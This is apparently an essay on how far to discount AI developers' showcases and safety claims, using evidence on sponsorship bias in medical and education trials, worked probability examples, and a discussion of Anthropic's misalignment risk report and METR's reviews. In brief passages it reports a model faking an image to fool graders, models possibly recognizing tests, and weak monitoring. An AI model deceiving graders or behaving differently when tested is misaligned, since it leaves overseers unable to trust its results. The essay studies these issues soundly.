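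Researchers with no product to sell can exaggerate even more than companies do. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) studied nudges, which are small changes in how people receive a choice or a message, such as a reworded letter. In academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two of the largest US "nudge units", teams that run such trials for governments, the average was 1.4 points. The journals' average was about six times as large, or about four times as large when each increase is measured relative to the share of people who would have acted without the nudge.

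DellaVigna and Linos had the results of every trial the two units ran, including the failures. They estimate that selective publication in journals explains about 70% of the gap, and that differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. Small trials made the problem worse. If a trial is so small that only a difference of at least 5 points would be statistically significant, and journals publish only significant results, then a nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points can be published only with an estimate at least three and a half times the true effect.

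The gap is much wider than those Oostrom and Wolf found between sponsored and independent studies. An academic's enthusiasm for a new AI tool may therefore need as much correction as a developer's, if failed attempts are equally easy to forget.

### What carries over to AI showcases

The medical and educational studies compare groups of results that could have been favorable or unfavorable. A developer would seldom have announced a showcase that failed, so a reader can't apply the Cochrane figure of 27% to Carlini's compiler. The figures from these studies are more relevant to AI evidence that resembles a trial, such as GitHub's experiment with Copilot, a benchmark score or a comparison between two rival models.

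For showcases, the causes of the gaps are a better guide than their exact size.

| Cause of the gap | Size in other fields | Likely size in AI showcases |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported failures | 20% to 90% of Oostrom's sponsorship effect; about 70% of the gap that DellaVigna and Linos found | Larger, because attempts are cheap and few developers register them |
| The maker's own test | Effects up to twice as large | Similar for in-house benchmarks, none where outsiders set the task |
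| Favourable sites and users | A fifth to a third of the expected energy saving in Allcott's study | Larger where the developer's experts run the project |
| Comparison with a rival | 83% of the average advantage, against 39% when the other trials had no industry funding | Possibly similar when developers test one another's models |
| Flattering conclusions | Favourable 34% more often | Similar in headlines, small for readers who check the details |

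Before a drug trial starts, researchers normally write a protocol that sets out what they will measure and how, and enter the trial in a public register. They compare the drug with a control, such as a placebo or another treatment. Two international guidelines, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* for protocols and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* for reports, also ask researchers to disclose financial ties. Both stress that a tie implies a risk of influence, not wrongdoing. Most AI demonstrations have no protocol, control or public registration. Carlini's attempts with earlier models served as a rough control, but nobody outside Anthropic knew in advance what he would count as success.

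A late-stage drug trial costs an average of $35 million and involves many doctors and patients, so it is hard to hide. Even so, Oostrom could find results for only about one registered trial in four. A $20,000 project by one employee is much easier to drop without anyone noticing. Outsiders know how many problems OpenAI's AI failed to solve in October only because the company gave the total.

Software results are easier for a reader to check than medical ones. A reader can't examine a patient's recovery or quickly repeat a drug trial, and usually can't see the data either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. The full protocol was available for 88% of them, but only five had openly available data. The results favoured the sponsor in 89% of the trials, and readers had to take most of those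 results largely on trust.

Outsiders can examine a program or proof that a developer publishes, so the evidence from medicine is no reason to doubt an existence claim that people have already checked. That evidence does apply to claims about reliability, autonomy and generality, which examining the program or proof does not settle.

The evidence from schools and energy companies probably applies better to AI than the evidence from drugs. Effexor is the same molecule whoever pays for the trial, but a model's performance depends on the harness, the computing budget and the person running it, much as a reading programme's results depend on the teacher. This gives an AI developer more ways to get an unrepresentative result without hiding anything. It also lets customers close part of the gap between their results and the developer's by copying its methods, which patients can't do with a drug.

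AI products also change much faster than drugs. Opower's reports stayed much the same as they spread, and their effect shrank as they reached less suitable households. An AI tool's effect may shrink in the same way as it spreads beyond enthusiasts, but the tool may also improve several times before most people start to use it. A discount that is right for today's model can therefore make a forecast for next year much too low.

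Developers also have less to gain from exaggerating when customers can easily find out. Someone with depression often can't tell whether a drug is working or they would have recovered anyway, but a programmer who asks a new model to fix a bug usually knows within the hour whether it worked, and can switch to a competitor the same day. The drop in the sponsorship effect after 2005 fits a theoretical prediction, cited by Oostrom, that exaggeration should shrink as the penalty for results that don't hold up increases. By the same reasoning, a developer's claim about a released model doing everyday work deserves less skepticism than its claim about an unreleased model, or about a task few customers will try.

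## Setting the size of the discount

Before putting a number on the discount, a reader has to decide whether a tie to the developer is itself a flaw or only a reason to look for flaws. Medical researchers argued about the same question in 2013, in a dispute over Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, a checklist for rating how far a trial's methods may have distorted its result.

### Whether funding is a bias in itself

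Lisa Bero, who studies companies' influence on research, argued that Cochrane should add funding to the checklist. Industry-funded trials favour the sponsor's product more often, so in her view funding fits the definition of a bias, and the existing items don't capture the difference. She said her opponents assumed reviewers could identify every mechanism of bias, measure it perfectly and correct for it.

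Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, replied that skilled professionals usually run industry trials and follow detailed written procedures. He saw little evidence that their methods were worse or that fraud was more common. He thought the problems came mainly from trials and outcomes that companies didn't report and from their choice of comparison treatments, and he wanted reviewers to look for those problems directly.

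Sterne's main example was Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In a large trial that Merck paid for, patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach problems than patients on an older drug, naproxen, but five times the risk of a heart attack. All 13 main authors had ties to Merck, and they suggested that naproxen protects the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne argued that the danger had been visible in the published results all along to anyone who looked past the authors' explanation. Bero could fairly answer that a warning about the funding might have made more people look past that explanation.

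Sterne also discussed the flu drug Tamiflu, whose maker had left many results unpublished. He thought it made little sense to mark down the published trials, because the distortion arose when reviewers combined them without the unpublished ones. Unreported failures distort the record of AI demonstrations in the same way.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*, examined 1,533 trials from three leading journals. Industry-funded trials were more often blinded, and 78% of them had results posted on the public register, compared with 41% of the others. The main result was positive in 82% of the industry-funded trials and 54% of the rest. Hughes and colleagues concluded that readers should judge a trial by its rigour and not its funder, but they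 looked only at published trials, so their sample left out the unpublished failures that worried Sterne.

Bero also co-wrote *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, the Cochrane review that found a sponsorship effect the standard checks couldn't explain. That finding supports her claim that the checklist missed something, but Sterne would have expected it too, because the checklist didn't cover unpublished trials or weak comparisons.

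Cochrane kept funding off the checklist, but *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh and Hróbjartsson, 2019) reports that about 30% of Cochrane reviews scored it anyway. The paper contrasts two reviews of drug trials. One put every industry trial at high risk of bias and rated its own evidence as very low quality. The other found no substantial difference between trials with and without industry money, although it had few without, and rated much of its evidence as moderate quality.

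The current checklist, RoB 2, still leaves funding out. According to Cochrane's *About Risk of Bias 2 (RoB 2)*, the checklist covers the mechanisms that produce bias, but not badly chosen comparisons or suppressed results. A separate tool, TACIT, is meant to help reviewers assess conflicts of interest. *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) describes how reviewers answer questions about a trial's funders and researchers, then judge whether they give cause for "notable concern". Reviewers can then check whether the overall conclusion changes when they exclude the trials that raise such concern. Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* says that reviewers could already use an unpublished version while its developers prepared a paper for early 2026.

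Readers can follow Sterne wherever there is something to inspect. If the developer has published its logs, its harness and the number of attempts, those should set the discount, and the developer's involvement adds little. If it has published none of them, Bero's argument is stronger, because the developer's involvement is then the best clue to what might be missing.

### How readers respond to disclosures

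In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and his colleagues tested how doctors respond to learning who paid for a drug trial. They made up three drugs and wrote a summary of a fictional trial for each. They randomly varied how rigorous the trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder.

NEJM Clinician reports that the doctors trusted rigorous trials more. If a company had funded a trial, they had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials. Medical Xpress (2012) quotes Kesselheim as saying that the doctors marked down strong and weak company-funded trials by similar amounts. This worried the researchers, and Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility".

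The doctors were clearly wrong to rate the methods of company trials as weaker when the summaries described identical methods. Their lower confidence in the drugs is easier to defend, because even a rigorous trial may be the only one of five that the company chose to publish. But a large, careful trial is less likely to produce a lucky result than a small, sloppy one, so readers should discount it less.

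Two other experiments found hardly any response to disclosure. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts of randomized controlled trials*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners summaries of real company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions. Compared with doctors who saw no disclosure, those who saw the funder's name had 0.2 points more confidence in the conclusion on a scale from 0 to 10, and those who also saw the authors' conflicts of interest had 0.4 points less. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was only large enough to detect a big effect. The fuller disclosure could still have lowered confidence by up to 1.3 points.

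Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, showed Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented drug. Those who read that a company had funded it rated its credibility 4.64 out of 10, and the others rated it 4.76. Yet the psychiatrists' average agreement that a drug company can influence a study's results was 8 out of 10. They knew about the problem in general but didn't apply that knowledge to the trial in front of them. They rated a negative result 0.8 points more credible than a positive one, so they may have been discounting positive results regardless of who funded the trial. The trial also had obvious weaknesses, which may have already lowered its ratings and left the funding disclosure with less effect.

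Disclosing that the author works for the developer therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will adjust correctly. Some will ignore the disclosure, and others will discount everything by the same amount.

### Discounting an estimate

If a developer reports a quantity, such as the time its tool saves, the reader needs to shrink the number and widen its margin of error. Two groups of statisticians published methods for doing this in 2009.

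Rebecca Turner and colleagues, in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, ask assessors to imagine an ideal study of the question and list how the real one differs from it. Some differences concern rigour, such as patients who dropped out. Others concern relevance, such as patients who were younger than the ones the assessors care about. For each difference, the assessors estimate how far it moved the result and how unsure they are. If the biases are independent and simply add up, the correction is:

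adjusted estimate = reported estimate − sum of the expected biases

adjusted variance = reported variance + sum of the biases' variances

The variance is the square of the standard error, and the usual margin of error is about two standard errors either way.

Suppose a developer's trial finds that its programming tool saves 30% of working time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points and a 95% interval from 20% to 40%. A reader wants to know how much time the tool would save an experienced team. She thinks the trial's simple tasks raised the result by about 8 points, with a standard error of 6, and that its keen volunteers added another 4, with a standard error of 3. Subtracting both gives her an adjusted estimate of 18%. Its variance is 25 + 36 + 9 = 70, so the standard error is 8.4 points and the 95% interval runs from 2% to 34%.

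Dividing by 1.7, the ratio from the education studies, would also give about 18%. But division alone would give a margin of 12% to 24%, which is far too narrow because this trial's result may be exaggerated by more or less than the average amount.

The wider margin matters most when there is other evidence. Suppose an independent trial of the same tool finds a saving of 10%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. If the reader takes both trials at face value and weights each by its precision, the developer's trial gets 59% of the weight and the combined estimate is 22%. Adjusting the developer's trial lowers its weight to 34% and the combined estimate to 13%.

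The expected bias can also be downward. Programmers in METR's second trial held back some of the tasks on which AI would have helped them most, so a reader should adjust the trial's estimate of how much AI helped upwards.

Nicky Welton and colleagues, including Sterne, rely more on past data than on judgment. In *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors*, they use collections of earlier reviews to estimate how much a given flaw usually shifts a trial's result and how much that shift varies, then apply those estimates to new trials with the same flaw. They found that flawed trials are likely to add little precision, however large or numerous, unless sound evidence is scarce.

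In the programming example, if the developer repeated its trial with ten times as many people, the adjusted margin would narrow only to between 4% and 32%, because a bigger sample doesn't correct for simple tasks and keen volunteers. But sound evidence is usually scarce when a model has just come out, so the developer's trial is still worth including. For now, Turner's method is the more practical of the two, because we have no large collection of paired AI results to estimate the usual shift from, and the few well-known cases that outsiders have tested are a poor substitute.

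### Discounting a yes-or-no claim

Other claims are either true or false, such as the claim that a model can usually complete a certain kind of job. For these, the reader needs a likelihood ratio. Let a be the chance that a fair test would produce the reported success if the claim is true, and b the chance if the claim is false. Let q be the chance that the developer would have published the same report regardless, for example by trying until something worked or by having its engineers do the hard parts.

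If the claim is true, the report can appear in two ways. It appears regardless with probability q, and otherwise it depends on a fair test, which adds (1 − q)a. The same reasoning applies with b if the claim is false. Dividing one total by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

LR = [q + (1 − q)a] / [q + (1 − q)b]

The table uses a = 0.8 and b = 0.05 and starts from a 20% belief in the claim.

| q | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
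|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

The ratio drops steeply at first. When the claim is false, a fair test succeeds only 5% of the time, so a q of 0.1 nearly triples the chance of a misleading report, to 14.5%. When the claim is true, the chance of a report rises only from 80% to 82%.

The formula also caps the ratio at 1/q, because the numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't be less than q. A reader who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the developer would have published regardless can't get a ratio of more than 10 to 1 from the report, however difficult the task was.

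Guessing q in the abstract is hard, so it helps to picture 100 developers whose models can't usually do the job and estimate how many would still have found a way to publish a post like this one. Comparing q with a number of attempts also helps. With the a and b used here, showing the best of five attempts gives a ratio of 4.4, about the same as a q of 0.15.

Each claim in a showcase needs its own q. Carlini could hardly have published a compiler that builds Linux if Claude hadn't produced one, so q is close to zero for the claim that Claude did so once. He might well have published the same post if nine in ten runs had failed, so q is much higher for the claim that Claude can do it reliably.

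### A worked example

Suppose a developer announces that its new model has translated an insurer's 300,000-line claims-handling program from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java. The job took nine days and $60,000 of model usage, which the developer supplied free. Two of the developer's engineers worked at the insurer throughout. The new program passes 98% of the insurer's tests, but neither company has published the code or the logs.

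A software manager elsewhere wants to know whether the model can usually do such a job for a competent team with good tests. Before the announcement, she thought there was a 30% chance that it could. She assumes that a fair test would succeed 80% of the time if it can and 10% if it can't. If she takes the announced success at face value, the likelihood ratio is 8 and her belief should rise to 77%.

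She then lists the ways in which the developer might have had this success to announce whatever the model's usual performance:

- It tried the same thing with many other companies and announced the one that worked: 25%.
- Its engineers did the hardest parts themselves: 15%.
- The program passes its tests but isn't good enough to use: 10%.

If these are independent, the chance that none of them happened is 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 57%, so q is 0.43. The likelihood ratio drops from 8 to 1.8, and her belief rises from 30% to only 44%.

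She can also work out in advance how each check would change that 44%. In the table, a check goes badly if it shows that the developer would have had a success to announce anyway, which makes the report worthless as evidence and returns her to 30%. An independent rerun differs because it produces a new result.

| Check | Belief if it goes well | Belief if it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how many companies the developer tried | 54% | 30% |
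| Read the logs for human help | 49% | 30% |
| Have an outsider test the new program | 47% | 30% |
| Do all three | 77% | 30% |
| Have an independent team translate another program | 86% | 15% |

The rerun would change her answer most, whatever the result, but it would also cost the most, quite possibly more than the $60,000 in the announcement. Asking about the number of attempts is the best of the cheap checks and may take only an email.

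Any one of the three easy checks would reduce the discount only slightly, because the other two doubts would remain. If all three found no problems, she could take the report at face value. On her own assumptions, however, there is about a 71% chance that at least one would find a problem.

How the developer came to have a success and what the reader believed beforehand matter more here than how hard the task was, though people who argue about a showcase tend to argue about difficulty. If she decided that the job was much harder, so that a fair test of an inadequate model would succeed 2% of the time instead of 10%, her belief would only rise from 44% to 46%. Halving q would raise it from 44% to 55%, and starting from 50% instead of 30% would raise it to 65%.

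### Errors in discounting

A reader can easily count one bias twice. Suppose the developer tells the manager that it tried five companies and succeeded with at least one. She should replace a and b with the chances of at least one success in five, which are almost 100% and 41%, and drop the 25% she had allowed for unreported attempts. Her belief stays at 44%, so that 25% was about right. If she forgets to drop it, she counts the unreported attempts twice and her belief falls to 39%. A reader who discounts for every mechanism and then discounts further because the developer paid also counts a bias twice, unless the extra discount covers something missing from the list.

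Treating several demonstrations from one developer as independent makes the opposite mistake. Say the developer announces three successful translations. Multiplying three ratios of 1.8 gives about 6, which would take the manager from 30% to 72%. That is right only if each project had its own separate chance of being a foregone conclusion. If the same habits lay behind all three, so that either all of them would have appeared regardless or none would, then q enters the formula once:

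LR = (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.8³) / (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.1³) ≈ 1.7

Her belief would then be 42%, slightly lower than after a single success, because a perfect record is a sign of selection. Even a good model would fail at least one of three fair tests about half the time. The right figure is probably between 42% and 72%. If the habits are the same throughout, the ceiling of 1/q means no number of further showcases could raise her belief above about 50%. The same kind of limit applies to Welton and colleagues' large, flawed trials.

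Kesselheim's doctors discounted every company trial by a similar amount, and a fixed percentage for AI demonstrations would be just as crude. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, compared 509 trials from leading journals and found that the gap between funders depended heavily on what the trials measured. Some drug trials used surrogate measures, such as blood tests or scans, in place of what happens to the patient. In those, the new drug multiplied the odds of a good result by 4.1 when companies paid and by 1.7 when non-profit organizations did. In drug trials that measured outcomes such as survival or symptoms, results did not differ significantly between funders. The trials tested different drugs, so some of the gap may come from the drugs themselves. Still, taking 40% off every company trial would have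 been too harsh on those that measured survival and too lenient on many that relied on blood tests. By analogy, a score on a developer's own benchmark probably needs a much larger discount than a report that customers are running the finished program every day.

A discount should also disappear once a direct check has removed the reason for it, as multiplication did for the factors of RSA-896. But a check removes only the doubt it addresses. If an outsider confirms that the insurer's new program works, the manager can stop worrying about its quality, but she has learned nothing about how many other companies the developer tried. After a successful rerun by an independent team, her remaining doubts about the original announcement would matter little. Her estimate would be 77% if she ignored the announcement and 86% if she gave it the weight she had worked out.

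## Using discounted evidence in forecasts and risk decisions

The software manager asked whether a model could usually translate a program like the insurer's. Someone forecasting demand for COBOL programmers, or a regulator worried about wrongly rejected claims, would ask a different question of the same announcement, so her 44% would be the wrong answer for both.

### Three forecast questions

A forecast question needs a deadline, a threshold and a stated way to settle it. Otherwise people end up arguing about what the words meant, as they did over whether Cursor's browser was "from scratch". A forecaster might write three questions about the insurer's program:

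1. Has anyone done it once? By the day after the announcement, has the owner of a COBOL program of at least 300,000 lines confirmed that an AI system translated it into Java, with any amount of human help, and that the result passes 95% of the owner's tests?
2. Can a paying user do it? Within a year of the announcement, will a company with no tie to an AI developer report that it paid list price for such a translation and has run its business on the result for three months?
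3. Is it common practice? Within five years, will a quarter of the insurers in a named industry survey say that they have replaced a main COBOL program mostly by AI translation?

The announcement settles the first question, unless the insurer and the developer both misreported the tests. It only shortens the expected wait for the other two. Suppose that if the model can usually do the job, there is a 10% chance each month that a paying user will report the first success, so the average wait is 10 months. If it usually can't, customers need luck or a better model, so the chance is 2.5% a month and the average wait is 40 months. If we also assume that common practice comes three years after the first success by a paying user, the manager's beliefs give these forecasts.

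| | Before the announcement | After it, discounted | After it, at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can usually do the job | 30% | 44% | 77% |
| A paying user succeeds within a year | 40% | 46% | 61% |
| Average wait for that success | 31 months | 27 months | 17 months |
| Average wait for common practice | 67 months | 63 months | 53 months |

After the discount, both waits are four months shorter. This noticeably changes the second forecast but barely changes the third, which depends mostly on budgets, regulators and how often insurers replace their software.

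A weakness of the second question is that a single success anywhere settles it. If enough companies try, the answer will be yes even for a model that nearly always fails. A buyer would learn more from a question about the success rate, such as whether at least six of the first ten companies to register an attempt will put the result to use. The wording should also make clear whether free credits count as a tie to the developer, since so many users now have them.

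### How quickly a discount goes out of date

These forecasts hold the monthly chances constant, but the chances rise as models improve. The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how fast. It consists of 240 real projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

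When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 projects. About eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Using the first score as a forecast for November 2026 would have given a number too low by a factor of 16.

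Anthropic sells Fable 5.2, so a cautious reader might divide its score of 41% by 1.7, the ratio between developers' and independent results in education. That gives 24%, still nearly ten times the best score of 13 months earlier. The discount can also be converted into time. Over those 13 months, the odds that the best agent would complete a project acceptably rose from about 1:39 to about 7:10, a 27-fold increase, or almost 30% a month. At that pace, a model that scored 24% would be only about three months behind one that scored 41%.

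Some of the rise came from changes in how the Center for AI Safety ran the models. It moved to stronger harnesses, gave each project up to 24 hours, and added a second agent that criticized the first one's work until the second agent accepted it or the budget ran out. It also capped spending at $50 per project for most models but $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Someone forecasting what customers can do should count these gains, because customers can copy the methods and $150 is a quarter of the average project's price. But the same gains make the scores a poor measure of how much the underlying models improved.

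The same team also found that a correction fitted to old models can be badly wrong for new ones. It tuned an automatic judge to agree with human judges on a group of earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of projects. The judge then scored two newer models much higher than people did, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8% instead of 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge could detect this only by opening the crude 3D model the picture was supposed to show. A forecaster who calculates a discount from last year's models should therefore date it and check it against new human-graded results.

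The index is better evidence about paying users than the showcases in Anthropic's announcement, which include two open problems about black holes and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. People outside Anthropic chose the index's 240 projects, and its success rate counts the failures. But it can't be used to answer the third question, since an agent may be able to do a job for years before most clients think of giving it one.

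### When one success is enough to prepare for

People responsible for preventing harm may have to act long before a capability is common. The practical question in the App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues was whether spammers could soon use agents to flood Apple with apps. Philanthropic funders and a Princeton laboratory paid for the experiment, so there was no product to promote.

The team spent about eight hours and $50 setting up the agent and ran two rehearsals that ended before contacting Apple. In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Approval took ten days, and most of the $1,000 bill came from the agent checking for updates every five minutes. Partway through, without being asked, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to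 $3.

For a company that wants one app, $1,000 is a fair first estimate. A spammer would set up the agent once and check on it far less often, so the $25 for building and submitting an app matters more. A thousand apps would cost $25,000 at that rate, compared with $1 million at the experiment's full cost of $1,000 per app.

People also stepped in five times during the experiment, four of them because of Apple's rules or faults in the test set-up. For example, a person had to log in to the developer account. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the team couldn't see how the agent would have answered them. A spam operation would therefore still need some human labour and a supply of accounts.

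One success can justify spending money despite these doubts. Suppose a flood of spam apps would cost a store $30 million if it had done nothing, but only $10 million if it had first spent $2 million on better screening. With p as the probability of a flood, the store should prepare if

p × $20 million > $2 million

which means whenever p is above 10%. Say its managers had put p at 5%, so that preparing would have saved $1 million on average and wasn't worth it. If they give the experiment a likelihood ratio of only 3, p rises to 14% and the average saving to $2.7 million. A ratio of 10 would raise p to 34% and the saving to $6.9 million. The managers should prepare in both cases, so they have no need to settle an argument about whether the right ratio is 3 or 10. Any ratio above 2.1 is enough.

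With a 14% chance of a flood, the managers should expect no flood about six times out of seven, and that outcome wouldn't show that they had been gullible. Some precautions, such as the researchers' early warning to Apple, take so little effort that they hardly need a calculation.

### Claims that a risk is low

A developer gains from reporting a success when it showcases a model, but from tests that find nothing when it claims the model is safe. Readers of a safety claim therefore have to ask how likely those tests were to find a problem.

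Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and a model without the flaw always passes the tests. If the tests catch the flaw nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch it half the time, the chance is still about 5%, and if they catch it one time in ten, it is about 9%. Running weak tests, like making many attempts at a hard task, makes the result the developer wants likely whatever the truth is.

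Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from lesser problems. The report's listed limitations included the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

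In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

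A reader needs to know more than that METR agreed with the rating, because if the rating depends on what the models can't yet do, it may not outlast the next few releases. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5, one of the rated models, and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

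An evaluator can collect a developer's promotional claims and check its safety argument against them. This helps because a developer has reason to overstate a model's capabilities when promoting it and to understate them when arguing that it is safe. In November, Anthropic told customers that its new models had helped its engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The company would find it hard to argue in a later risk report that the same models are poor at long engineering projects.

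Anthropic's disclosures seem to be more than salesmanship. The August rating was a step worse than the earlier one from October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk very low, though not fully negligible. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi picks out some embarrassing admissions, including that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources and that a production training run directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. A company has little reason to invent such incidents, so the admissions are strong evidence that they happened. But they reassure readers about the overall risk only if Anthropic left out nothing worse, and METR's remark about the withheld examples is a reason to doubt that.

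METR's agreement with Anthropic deserves more weight than agreement from a reviewer who never disagrees, because METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, METR wrote that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

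### What makes an evaluator independent

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes independence as having no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the equity condition more easily than the operational one, because it can't study an unreleased model or an internal report without the developer's permission. Its arrangements with Anthropic changed a lot over three months in 2026.

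| METR's work | What METR used | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Mainly Anthropic's information, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview, plus 10 working days of testing | Review and edit it |
| October, review of the misalignment claim | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it, though it did neither |
| November, assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information |

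In a note above its findings, METR (2026) published the September terms and said that the work was unpaid. In the November case, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. So METR knew more than before, but outsiders had to take more of its reasoning on trust. This matters more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

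Some critics doubt that METR deserves that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is understaffed, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that its staff wouldn't meet the legal standard of independence for auditors. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's published disagreements count against the idea that it tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear, but they don't resolve the concern about access, since nobody has yet seen what happens when METR reaches a conclusion that would keep Anthropic from making a major release.

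Paying an evaluator creates a more familiar problem, a conflict of interest. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government money would be better. Because so much money is at stake, a finding in Anthropic's favour from Accenture should count for less than the same finding from an evaluator with no financial stake, at least until Accenture has published a finding unfavourable to Anthropic.

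An evaluator can also have a reputation to protect. Members of the shadow evaluation team acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their well-known views could influence their work. A critic who has predicted failure for years has a stake in the result, much as an employee does, so a reader should check the work of either for convenient tasks, unreported runs and conclusions stronger than the data. In the App Store experiment, several members of the same team reported a result that favoured the agents, which is some evidence that they publish what they find.

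### Remedies

Registering a test in advance would help with risk claims as much as with showcases. A developer could publish the tests it plans to run on its next model, the result that would make it delay release, and its estimate of how often each test would catch a real problem. Outsiders could then see whether the developer had changed that threshold after the results came in. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence.

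Adversarial collaboration addresses evaluators' own opinions by having people who expect different results design a test together, agree beforehand on what would change their minds, and report any remaining disagreement. The shadow evaluation team did part of this by recruiting collaborators with other views. They agreed that the agents had failed, but some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they had become stuck on an early idea. This difference matters for predicting whether next year's models will do better, because better prompts might fix the second problem sooner than the first.

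Releasing logs and other raw evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluator as well as the developer. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that if evaluators published only their verdicts, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and nobody would be able to tell. She admits that full openness is impossible, and that METR's report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

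None of this works if the developer can deny evaluators access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR evaluators access comparable to an employee's and agreed not to veto their conclusions. These terms improve on those of the October review, but the November redactions show that a company can give up its veto and still keep most of the evidence private. A fixed-term contract or a law would protect access better than goodwill. Kapoor and colleagues also want developers to give outsiders early access to models and to promise not to punish safety researchers whose tests break the terms of service.

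### The case for heavy discounting and for light discounting

Heavy discounting makes most sense when a mistake would do much more harm than waiting. An insurer that moves its claims to a faulty program may wrongly reject thousands of people before anyone notices. If it waits six months, it will probably get better outside evidence, a better model and a lower price. Another showcase from the developer won't help much if its examples were selected the same way. The case for heavy discounting is stronger for safety claims, because the harm may be irreversible and the developer usually controls most of the evidence.

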